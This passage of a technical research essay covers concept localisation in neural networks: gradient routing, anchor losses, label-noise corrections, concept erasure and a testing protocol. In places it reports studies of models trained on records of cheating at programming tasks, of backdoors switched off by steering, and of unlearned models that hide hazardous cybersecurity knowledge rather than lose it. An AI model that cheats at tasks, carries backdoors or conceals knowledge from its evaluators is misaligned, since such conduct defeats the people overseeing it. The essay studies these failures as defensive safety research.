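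They also applied routing to a 32-billion-parameter model, which they fine-tuned on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of these records involved cheating, and a random fifth of the cheating records were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks, and a model trained with the same procedure but without routing cheated on about 80%. They ran each method only once. The comparison with perfect filtering suggests that deletion made the model less likely to cheat than if it had never seen examples of cheating.

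Routing can remove too little or too much. The removable neurons may learn something from the labelled cases that doesn't carry over to the unlabelled ones, so deleting them doesn't remove what the network learned from the unlabelled cases. These neurons also learn from ordinary unlabelled examples, so deleting them can remove skills that the task requires. In many of their tests, Ward and colleagues found that routing performed worse on the intended task than a simple penalty did.

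### Masks compared with anchors

A mask determines which weights learn from an example, whereas an anchor loss pushes the example's activations toward a chosen direction. One can delete the MLPs that GRAM adds for virology or monitor how active they are, but they can write to the residual stream in any direction, so knowing their location does not provide a direction along which to read or suppress the concept there. With an anchor loss, the direction is known, but the weights that write to it may be anywhere in the network.

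The "California" experiment lies between the two, because its masks acted on coordinates of the stream. The same idea would work for any direction v if one replaced the gradient g at labelled positions with its component along v, (g·v)v. For g = (−0.5, −0.2) and v = (1, 0), this gives (−0.5, 0). The update then moves the activation along v only as far as this helps predict the next token, whereas an anchor loss keeps pulling the activation until it reaches v, whether or not this improves prediction.

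An anchor loss can conflict with the task's gradient, but the whole network still learns from labelled examples. Masking creates no competing objective, but it discards part of what the network would have learned from each labelled example, as the SGTM model's poor knowledge of biology shows. Neither method removes a copy of the concept that unlabelled examples have already created elsewhere. Masking prevents labelled examples from adding to that copy, while under an anchor loss the task gradient can keep strengthening both copies.

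## How each method responds to label errors

A label error does harm only through the weight updates it changes, so its effect depends on how a method uses labels. In gradient masking, the simplest case, a passage about the concept that has no label trains every weight, so the network can learn some of the concept outside the reserved region. An unrelated passage with a false label trains only the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns nothing from it. In both cases, the weights that change are still updated to reduce the task loss, except with the negative masks that Cloud and colleagues used, where a false label makes the general weights worse at predicting ordinary text.

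An anchor loss moves the activations themselves, so a false label can draw an unrelated concept toward the reserved direction.

### Pulls on the right and wrong concepts

For an activation of length 1 at an angle θ to the chosen direction v, the anchor loss is 1 − cos θ. Its slope with respect to θ is sin θ, which gives the strength of the pull. Over many training steps, the average pull on a group of similar examples is

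λ × (share of the data) × (label rate) × sin θ

where the label rate is the share of the group's examples that carry the label. Random missing labels lower every group's rate by the same factor, which has the same average effect as a smaller λ. False labels add pulls on groups that should have none.

Fraser and Wielopolski label colours at a rate of 0.08[r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸, which is 8% for pure red and 0.08 × 0.75⁸, or about 0.8%, for orange (1, 0.5, 0). If both colours are equally common and equally far from v, the pull on red is about ten times the pull on orange. Blue never gets a label because its r is 0.

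Suppose all three colours start at 90 degrees to v and move independently, and no other force acts on them. Then tan(θ/2) shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the label rate. The table gives each colour's angle when red, under the original rule, has come within 6 degrees of v.

| Labels | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 6° | 73° | 90° |
| Half of the labels missing at random | 25° | 81° | 90° |
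| Extra false labels on 0.1% of everything | 6° | 71° | 88° |
| Extra false labels on 4% of blue | 6° | 73° | 25° |

Doubling λ or the training time would fully undo the damage in the second row. The last two rows show that the share of false labels poorly predicts the harm they do. In a grid of 512 colours, the original rule assigns about 0.44 labels per pass through the grid. False labels on 0.1% of all colour appearances add another 0.51, so more than half of all labels are false, yet blue moves by only 2 degrees. False labels on 4% of blue's appearances add just 0.04 per pass, or 8% of the total, but move blue by 65 degrees.

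Colours in a real network don't move independently, because they share components such as a layer's biases. Scattered false labels all push on these shared components and can shift all the colours toward v. Labels on whole equations had this effect in Fraser's first anchored transformer, and a repulsive loss counteracted it.

The sin θ factor also makes false labels relatively stronger as training goes on. Once red is within 6 degrees of v, a correct label pulls it with a strength of 0.1, while a false label on a colour at 90 degrees still pulls that colour with full strength. This is a reason to reduce the anchor weight late in training, as the autoencoder schedules did.

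Fraser and Wielopolski describe their method as robust to label noise, and they compare their random labels to those from automated sentiment analysis and inconsistent crowd workers. Their results are good evidence that anchoring tolerates missing labels and near misses. Their experiments don't test mistakes like labelling a passage about debt as red, because their rule gives nearly all of its imprecise labels to colours close to red. Fraser and Wielopolski also expect that concepts with more complicated shapes than colour may need a larger share of labels.

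### When errors turn a direction

The difference between two groups' mean activations shows more precisely which errors do lasting damage. Let μ₁ be the mean activation of examples with the concept and μ₀ the mean of those without it. Suppose a share a of the labelled examples lack the concept, a share b of the unlabelled examples have it, and both kinds of error are random. The measured difference is then

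[(1 − a)μ₁ + aμ₀] − [bμ₁ + (1 − b)μ₀] = (1 − a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Random errors therefore shorten the difference vector but do not change its direction. Suppose the first coordinate represents redness and the second represents finance. Red passages average (2, 0) and the rest average (0, 0), with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. In the last row of the table, all the false labels are on passages about debt, which average (0, 2) but are too rare to affect the mean of the unlabelled group.

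| Errors | Labelled mean | Unlabelled mean | Difference | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0° |
| Random | (1.4, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (1.2, 0) | 0° |
| False labels all on debts | (1.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0) | (1.2, 0.6) | 27° |

Suppressing the tilted direction changes a red passage from (2, 0) to (0.4, −0.8). The passage keeps a fifth of its redness and gains a negative finance component. A passage about debt changes from (0, 2) to (−0.8, 1.6), so the intervention also alters the finance concept, which it should have left unchanged.

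More labels help with random errors, but they don't correct the tilt caused by the debt errors; they only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise. A mean over n examples has a sampling error proportional to 1/√n. If random errors shrink the difference to 0.6 of its length, restoring the original precision takes about (1/0.6)² = 2.8 times as many labels.

Shrinkage also explains why mild noise did little harm in the disentanglement experiments. Locatello and colleagues gave each label a 10% chance of being random. If random values average 0.5, a true value of 0.8 becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 on average. The averages move slightly toward 0.5 but stay in the same order.

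A concept's direction can be inaccurate even when every label is correct, because the two groups of examples may differ in something besides the concept. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to filter out such differences in Llama-3.1-8B. They broke its activations down with a sparse autoencoder and kept only the units whose average activity differed most between the two groups. They then rebuilt the activations from those units and took the difference between the two groups' means. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the share of answers that steering changed in the intended direction rose from 16% to 26%. For refusal, it fell from 34% to 32% at best.

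Each concept has only 50 prompts, so those changes amount to five prompts and one prompt, respectively. Each figure is also the best of four settings. The filter would also fail on the debt errors, because a finance unit would differ strongly between the labelled and unlabelled passages and the filter would keep it.

### Missing labels treated as negatives

An anchor loss ignores unlabelled examples, but an auxiliary head or concept bottleneck trained with cross-entropy usually counts them as negatives. In positive-unlabelled learning, some positives have labels and all other examples have none. Elkan and Noto (2008) worked out what a classifier learns in this situation in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*.

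Let y = 1 if an example x has the concept and s = 1 if it has a label. Assume that there are no false labels and that every positive example has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever its content. Then

P(s = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1) × P(y = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

A classifier trained to predict the labels therefore learns the true probability multiplied by c. Because c is constant, the classifier still ranks examples correctly. In the earlier corpus, the labeller marked 450 of the 10,000 passages about red things, so c = 0.045. An unmistakably red passage gets a probability of 0.045, so a detector with the usual threshold of 0.5 would never flag a passage. The right threshold is c/2, or about 0.02.

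The classifier settles at a probability of 0.045 for red passages because the training gradients balance there. Each labelled red passage raises the score with a gradient of magnitude 0.955, and each unlabelled one lowers it with a gradient of magnitude 0.045, but unlabelled red passages are 21 times as common.

The concept remains easy to read. If the corpus has a million passages, the 50 false labels fall on about 0.005% of the passages that are not red. If they are spread evenly, those passages score about −9.9 before the logistic function, compared with −3.1 for red passages. But the lower probability matters when a model uses its value in later calculations. In Steerling-8B, for example, a concept's probability multiplies its embedding, so many missing labels would weaken the concept's contribution unless the embedding grew to compensate.

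Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over labelled examples held out from training. They tested this on artificial data with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, where a fifth of the positives had labels, so the true c was 0.2. Twenty labelled examples were enough to estimate it at 0.193.

Their other remedy splits each unlabelled example into a positive copy with weight w and a negative copy with weight 1 − w, where

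w = ((1 − c)/c) × P(s = 1 | x) / (1 − P(s = 1 | x))

With c = 0.2 and a predicted label probability of 0.1, w = 4 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.44. Elkan and Noto applied both remedies to a protein database with 2,453 known members, using 4,906 unlabelled records that contained 348 undiscovered members. Both remedies did better than the best earlier method.

#### When c is unknown or varies

The estimate of c assumes that a labelled example's content leaves no doubt that it has the concept. If labelled passages look only 80% likely to be about the colour, the average output is about 0.8c, so the estimate is too low. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that the data cannot determine c without some such assumption. For example, if 0.045% of a corpus has correct labels for "red", the concept might occur in 1% of passages with c = 0.045, or in 0.1% with c = 0.45.

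Keyword labels also break the assumption that c is the same for every positive example. Suppose a passage about a scarlet car is certainly about something red, but has only a 2% chance of being labelled because it never uses the word "red". Another passage uses the word but has only a 10% chance of being about the colour, and the labeller marks 90% of such passages that are about it. The classifier learns probabilities of 0.02 for the first passage and 0.09 for the second, so no single threshold can accept the certain passage and reject the doubtful one.

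According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods for such data either have to estimate each example's chance of getting a label or make overly restrictive assumptions about the labelling. The paper proposes a more general assumption. For a concept in text, a more direct remedy would be to label some examples that the keywords miss, since even a few would give passages like the one about the scarlet car some influence on the direction.

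### Correcting the loss for known error rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow for missing and false labels together. Let m be the share of examples with the concept that lack a label, and f the share of examples without it that have one. If errors depend only on whether the concept is present, the probability of a label is

P(label | x) = (1 − m − f) × P(concept | x) + f

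Setting f = 0 gives Elkan and Noto's result with c = 1 − m. The formula also shows why equal error rates are relatively harmless in theory. With m = f = 0.1, for example, a true probability of 0.5 stays 0.5, so the best yes-or-no decisions don't change.

If the rates are known, one can change the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Let ℓ₁ be the loss of a prediction when the concept is present and ℓ₀ its loss when the concept is absent. The corrected losses must average to ℓ₁ over examples with the concept and to ℓ₀ over those without it. Solving these two conditions gives

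labelled: [(1 − f)ℓ₁ − mℓ₀] / (1 − m − f)

unlabelled: [(1 − m)ℓ₀ − fℓ₁] / (1 − m − f)

If m = 0.3, f = 0.1 and the prediction is 0.8, then ℓ₁ = 0.22 and ℓ₀ = 1.61. The corrected loss is −0.47 for a labelled example and 1.84 for an unlabelled one. An example with the concept has a label 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.47) + 0.3 × 1.84 = 0.22, which equals ℓ₁ as intended.

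The same algebra applies to an anchor loss, where ℓ₁ = 1 − cos θ and ℓ₀ = 0. The corrected loss for an unlabelled example is then −fℓ₁/(1 − m − f), which pushes it gently away from v. Across examples without the concept, this push exactly cancels the pulls from random false labels. This is another reason to add weak repulsion to an anchor, although the repulsive losses in the colour experiments have different formulas and were used to clear the axis.

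A simpler alternative keeps the original loss but weights labelled and unlabelled examples differently. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the right weights are (1 + m − f)/2 for labelled examples and (1 − m + f)/2 for unlabelled ones, or 0.6 and 0.4 in this example. If only 4.5% of positives are labelled and there are almost no false labels, each labelled example should count about 43 times as much as an unlabelled one.

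Corrections become less stable as errors increase, because dividing by 1 − m − f amplifies random variation. With 95.5% of labels missing, the divisor is 0.045, which amplifies the variation 22-fold. Natarajan and colleagues found a similar limit in their experiments. With 40% of the labels flipped, their corrected loss reached 98.5% accuracy on simple two-dimensional data, but on four of six real data sets it was at most 1.5 points more accurate than always guessing the more common class. It did much better with 20% flipped. On heart disease, for example, accuracy was 83% at 20% noise and 57% at 40%. Using somewhat wrong error rates in the correction usually made little difference.

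### Memorising wrong labels

These derivations assume that a classifier learns the average label for each kind of example. A large network can instead learn the individual labels, including the wrong ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed this by replacing some or all of the labels in an image data set with random ones. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly however many were random, with the same training settings. They needed several passes through the data, and could fit the random labels because each image kept the same label throughout.

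If a network memorises its training labels, Elkan and Noto's relation no longer holds on the training data. The network gives red passages a probability near 1 if they are labelled and near 0 if they are not, instead of c. Loss correction can make this worse. In the example above, the corrected loss of a labelled passage contains −mℓ₀, and ℓ₀ grows without limit as the prediction approaches 1. A flexible network can therefore lower its loss indefinitely by moving its predictions closer to the labels. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it weakens as the set of functions a model can fit grows.

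A network that can memorise labels can still learn real patterns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses why such networks perform well on new images when the labels are correct, even without regularisation (training penalties and similar measures that discourage overfitting). It also notes that regularisation usually does not stop networks from fitting random labels closely.

Label errors do the most harm in small data sets, which may partly explain why noise hurt concept bottlenecks so much. Flipping present and absent labels at the same rate should leave the best decisions unchanged, yet even a 10% flip rate made the bird models of Park and colleagues much less accurate. There were fewer than 60 photos per species, so errors had little chance to average out. Flips also make it harder to tell which attributes are rare. At a flip rate of 40%, most attributes were labeled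 present about 2,000 times, whatever their true frequency.

Each colour appeared many times in the colour autoencoder's training, with a freshly drawn label each time, so there were no fixed errors to memorise and the randomness averaged out. A language model usually sees a passage too few times to memorise its label, but it can still learn a general rule from passages that repeat the same mistake. If every passage with the phrase "in the red" has the label, the model can learn that rule in a single pass and apply it to new text. Consistent errors are therefore probably a greater danger in pretraining than random ones.

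If a few labelled passages appear many times, the anchor loss could also cause the network to memorise them and move only those passages toward v. Measuring the angle to v on labelled passages kept out of training would reveal this.

### Errors in labels written by models

Labels written by language models are likely to contain consistent errors, because a model tends to mislabel similar passages in the same way. Such errors can have little visible effect on task performance, as with the bird attributes that ChatGPT supplied to Park and colleagues. The ratings of Steerling-8B's labels could also fail to reveal them, because the same model wrote the original tags and gave the ratings. Neither project measured how much such errors change a concept's direction.

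People can find the most damaging false labels by checking a small sample. If someone reads 100 of the 500 passages labelled "red", they should find about ten false ones. If most of these are about debt, a rule that excludes such passages would remove most of the tilt. Missing labels take more work to find. In a corpus of a million passages with 9,550 unlabelled red ones, a person would have to read 1,000 random unlabelled passages to find about ten. Searching for synonyms such as "scarlet" would be faster but would find only passages containing words that someone had thought to search for.

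### Comparing the methods

The table combines the published tests of each method. "Unknown" means the experiments used only one set of labels or did not reach a clear failure.

| Method | Labels needed | Errors tested | Highest level tolerated | What failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised disentanglement | 100 images, ideally with every factor | Coarse values, 10% random values, unlabelled factors | 10% random values, the only level tested | Training on partial labels was no better than selecting with them |
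| Concept bottlenecks | Every concept on every example | 10% to 40% flipped, ChatGPT labels | 10% on animals, less on birds | Attributes that identify a species |
| Corpus-wide supervision (Steerling-8B) | Machine labels on all text | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anchoring in an autoencoder | About 0.09% of samples | Missing labels and near misses, at one level | 92% missing for pure red | Unknown |
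| Anchoring in a transformer | About 0.12% of lines | The same, with labels on whole lines | 92% missing for lines starting with pure red | Other colours drifted toward the anchor |
| Gradient masking | Most text on the concept, plus some reliable negatives for SGTM | Random missing and false labels | 40% missing, with at most 2% leakage | Removal, when half of the labels were missing for GRAM |

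The percentages are not directly comparable because the same label error affects each method differently. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and two colours are much more alike than most pairs of concepts in text.

The most important untested case for anchoring is false labels concentrated on an unrelated concept. This would be easy to test in the colour transformer. One could label 4% of the equations containing blue as "red", measure how far blue moves toward the anchor, and compare that with the movement when the same number of false labels is spread over all colours.

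## Testing whether the chosen direction holds the whole concept

A direction v holds the whole concept "red" if one can read red from the component along v, the model relies on this component, and the network stores red nowhere else. A probe on z·v tests the first condition, and an intervention on v tests the second. The third is the hardest to test because it concerns everything outside v. One can remove v and probe what remains for red, or delete v from the weights and measure how quickly the model relearns red. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) adds a requirement called stability, which is that the space outside v should keep its information about everything except red.

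### Reading a concept without using it

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most methods learned one direction per concept from 144 examples. For detection, they measured AUC on held-out passages, some of which used a word from the concept in another sense. For steering, they had a language model rate each output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction, then took the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

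| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was almost the best detector but almost the worst at steering. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, so a high detection score may reflect little more than vocabulary. The models had no anchored concepts, and the test covered amplification but not suppression. Still, the result for the direction trained for both detection and steering suggests that an anchor might work better if training also shaped its effect on the output.

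Training on detection alone can make an intervention useless. *Measuring What Matters* simulated a decision task in which at most one concept was corrected per case. The corrections raised a plain bottleneck's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%, but a probabilistic bottleneck's accuracy stayed at 87.5%. The probabilistic model replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training fitted these vectors only to the concept detector, and they ended up nearly identical.

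Tests that intervene on a direction also need random directions for comparison. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates) in 16 language models. Steering along a probe's direction worked no better than steering along random ones. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

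### Removing what a linear probe can read

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) remove a concept using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the concept, project the activations so that the classifier's score no longer varies, and train another classifier on the result. They repeat this until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class.

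If a network stores red in two coordinates, as (1, 1) for red things and (0, 0) for everything else, INLP may remove one coordinate in the first round and the other in the second, erasing anything else stored in them. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 1), also makes the two groups identical, but leaves the perpendicular direction (1, −1) for other concepts. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection of this kind hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as several rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other words less.

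*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant one, for any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. If the means are equal, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same for every class, because it equals the prediction for the mean activation. Always making that average prediction does at least as well, because a convex loss averaged over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction.

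Conversely, suppose a share p of examples have the concept, and the means of the examples with and without it are μ₁ and μ₀. A logistic classifier that starts from zero weights and the correct base rate has the loss gradient p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁), so if the means differ, a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

According to the theorem, suppressing an anchor direction v hides a concept from linear probes exactly when the difference in means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, lies entirely along v. For example, if v is the first axis and δ = (0.8, 0.1), suppressing v leaves a difference of 0.1 in the second coordinate. If that coordinate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the groups are equally common, a threshold on it classifies only 52% of examples correctly. But if the same difference remained in each of 1,280 independent coordinates, a linear probe could combine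 the coordinates and reach 96%.

LEACE is also the name of a method that makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose δ = (1, 0), both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. For an activation that differs from the mean by (1, 0.5), the fraction is 0.6, so LEACE leaves (0.4, 0.5). Ordinary projection would leave (0, 0.5). LEACE keeps the 0.4 because the second coordinate already predicts it (0.8 × 0.5). This makes it gentler than plain suppression when concepts are correlated.

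The formula uses the weights Σ⁻¹δ to measure the concept in the activation but subtracts along δ. In this example, the two vectors are 39 degrees apart. A probe learns weights suited to measuring a concept, which may partly explain why probes steered so badly in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

LEACE can delete far fewer dimensions than INLP. When removing 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left some linear information. LEACE deleted 17, the most dimensions that the differences between 18 class means can span. Erasing parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes identified them best at earlier layers.

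### What a linear test misses

Equal means do not imply that the concept is gone. Take the copy of red that is +1 in English text and −1 in French, and suppose that it is 0 for everything else. In a balanced sample, both groups have a mean of 0, so by the theorem a linear probe trained with a convex loss learns nothing. But a network with two ReLU units can compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

which is 1 for every red passage and 0 for every other. A linear probe trained only on English would also separate them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues warn of the same problem with biographies, where gender might be hidden in the whole data set but readable among nurses.

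Even a linear score can still help distinguish red passages from others when both groups have the same mean. Suppose all non-red passages score 0, while three quarters of the red passages score +1 and the rest score −3. Both means are 0, but a random red passage outranks a random non-red passage 75% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal means don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5.

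In Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Another non-linear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one probe's failure is weak evidence that a concept is gone. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* that preventing one non-linear classifier from recovering a concept did not prevent others from recovering it.

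In a language model, a flexible enough probe can nearly always recover red at early layers. As long as words like "scarlet" and "green" still have different activations after v is removed, the probe can memorize which activations belong to red words. Its success shows only that the words remain distinct, not that the network represents what the red words have in common. A fairer test is to train the probe on some red words and evaluate it on others.

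#### When complete erasure is possible

*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that would make complete erasure hopeless, but the theorem is false as stated. According to the theorem, any edit that makes activations independent of a concept changes them more than replacing them all with their mean, unless the edit makes them all identical. For a counterexample, suppose an activation is (c, u), where c marks the concept, u is unrelated, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting c to zero removes the concept completely, keeps u and causes a mean squared change of 1, while replacing every activation with the mean causes a change of 2.

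An anchor is meant to create this favourable case, but correlation between u and c remains a problem. If u also carries evidence about c, as "legal" does about "formal tone", making the activations independent of c requires removing part of u.

Yang and colleagues' method, Concept Concentration, also changes the model to make a concept easier to remove. They fine-tune a model to name any harmful concepts in a request before it answers, aiming to gather harmfulness into a linear subspace. In tests on four models, this made interventions more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and performance on mathematics and code held up. Their supporting proof concerns the covariance between activations and the harmfulness label. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance is always a single vector, so the proof does not rule out non-linear copies of the concept.

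### When other parts of the network compensate

A network has redundancy when several copies of a concept all contribute to its output. Self-repair differs in that a component changes its behaviour only after an intervention disables another. Suppose one block adds a = 2 to the logit of "crimson", and a later block reads a and adds max(0, 1.5 − a), which is normally 0. Deleting the first block's contribution makes the later block add 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5. If the later block were held at its original output of 0, the logit would fall by the full 2, so the amount of repair is 1.5.

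Shone and Dunlap found considerable redundancy in how models recall facts. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, says that for 15 of the 18 facts tested, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers disrupted the neurons used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer. Similarly, a model with red suppressed might produce orange instead, so a wrong answer does not show that the concept has been completely removed.

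*LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing to prevent later layers from using information that survives erasure. The method fits an eraser to the first layer, passes the edited activations to the next layer, fits another eraser there, and so on. Erasers that were all fitted to the original model could fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is higher than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies on that text. The intervention on Pythia must therefore have done more than remove useful information. Random subspaces are also a lenient control, because they usually contain less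 of the activations' variation than the subspace for a common concept.

### Can geometry limit side effects in advance?

Fraser's plan for transformers relies on predicting an intervention's side effects from angles. Suppression moves an activation of length 1 by |cos θ|, where θ is its angle to v. If the later layers can amplify a change by at most a factor of K, the output changes by at most K|cos θ|.

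This bound is useful only if K is small. In a 64-dimensional stream, an unrelated direction typically has a cosine of 0.125 with v. If K were 16, suppression could change an unrelated token's logit by 2, which multiplies its odds by about 7. K depends partly on self-repair and normalisation, and Hewitt's counterexamples show how irregular the later layers can be.

Where suppression is applied, it does not change an activation exactly perpendicular to v. But other tokens in the same passage may have a component along v, and attention can carry the changes in their activations to the perpendicular one. Angles can therefore predict which concepts are most at risk, but measuring how much the model's output changes requires running it.

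### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, reported in November 2026 that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to answer multiple-choice cybersecurity questions by choosing a letter.

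凤凰网 reports that when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations in a common direction whenever the text was about cybersecurity. Removing that one direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

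An anchor can fail in the same way. Suppressing v may disrupt the path from red to the output while the model still encodes red elsewhere, and someone looking only at the model's answers could not tell this from removal. Ranking the possible answers by probability is a more sensitive test, but it can also miss knowledge that no longer shows up in the output.

Relearning can reveal knowledge that a model retains after unlearning. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the tested facts recovered to 88% of its original level. The fine-tuning could not have taught these facts, so they must have survived in the weights.

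*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) suggests that erased knowledge returns partly because most erasure methods leave the embedding layer unchanged. This matters for anchoring because pooled labels placed red mainly in the colour transformer's embeddings. Anyone ablating v from the weights should include the embedding table and check whether the embeddings of red words still resemble one another in the remaining coordinates.

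### Whether the direction survives fine-tuning

Fixing a concept's direction during pretraining is of little use if later training moves it. There is some reason to expect the concept to stay where it is, because moving red from v to another direction would require coordinated changes in every part of the network that writes or reads it. A rotated network performs identically, so these changes would not reduce the loss on the new task.

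Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This reuse helped an AI auditor identify hidden behaviours in 58 fine-tuned models. 凤凰网 reports that the auditor was right in 40% of audits when it saw only outputs, 61% when it could also steer along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it could also read the neurons. The result is encouraging but indirect, because the nonlinearity ties neurons, but not directions in the residual stream, to particular axes.

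During Steerling-8B's instruction tuning, the top words for its concepts continued to match the concepts' names, but the known concepts came to share more information with the rest of the network. A concept can therefore keep its meaning at the chosen place while copies of it form elsewhere.

Fine-tuning while v is suppressed is a stricter test. If the new task requires red, training favours any other way the network can represent it. *LEACE* raises a similar concern that, if concepts are erased during training, the optimiser might learn to encode them in completely non-linear ways.

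### A test protocol

The following protocol would test all three claims for "red" in a small language model. The thresholds for success should be fixed before training.

1. **Train three sets of models**, each with several seeds. The first has the anchor. The second is identical except that the weights of the anchor and any repulsive losses are zero. The third has no anchor and never sees passages about red things.
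2. **Set aside test passages.** They should include words that the labeller missed, such as "scarlet", other languages, and false friends such as "in the red". Divide the red words into two halves, A and B.
3. **Test reading.** At each layer, measure how well z·v detects red in the test passages. Compare it with a word-counting classifier and with the best linear probe on the unanchored models.
4. **Test use.** Suppress v and measure the loss on red passages, on related ones such as orange, and on unrelated text, and have people or another model judge written answers. Repeat this with random directions along which activations vary equally, and with the LEACE direction in the unanchored models. Then hold the later layers at their original outputs to measure self-repair.
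5. **Test the remainder.** After suppression, measure how much of the difference in means is left. Train linear and non-linear probes on the words in half A and test them on half B, both on all the text and within each language.
6. **Test relearning.** Ablate v from the weights, including the embeddings. Fine-tune on passages with words from half A and count the steps until the model handles half B as well as it did before ablation. Do the same with the LEACE direction in the unanchored models, and fine-tune the models that never saw red in the same way until they reach the same level.
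7. **Test durability.** Fine-tune an intact copy of each anchored model on an unrelated task, once normally and once with v suppressed, and repeat the tests of reading, use and the remainder.

Suppose the models that never saw red take 350 steps to learn it, and the ablated unanchored models take 50. If the ablated anchored models also take about 50, most of what the network had learned about red was probably outside v, even if every probe failed. If they take about 350, and the tests of reading and use also succeed, that is good evidence that v held nearly all of it.
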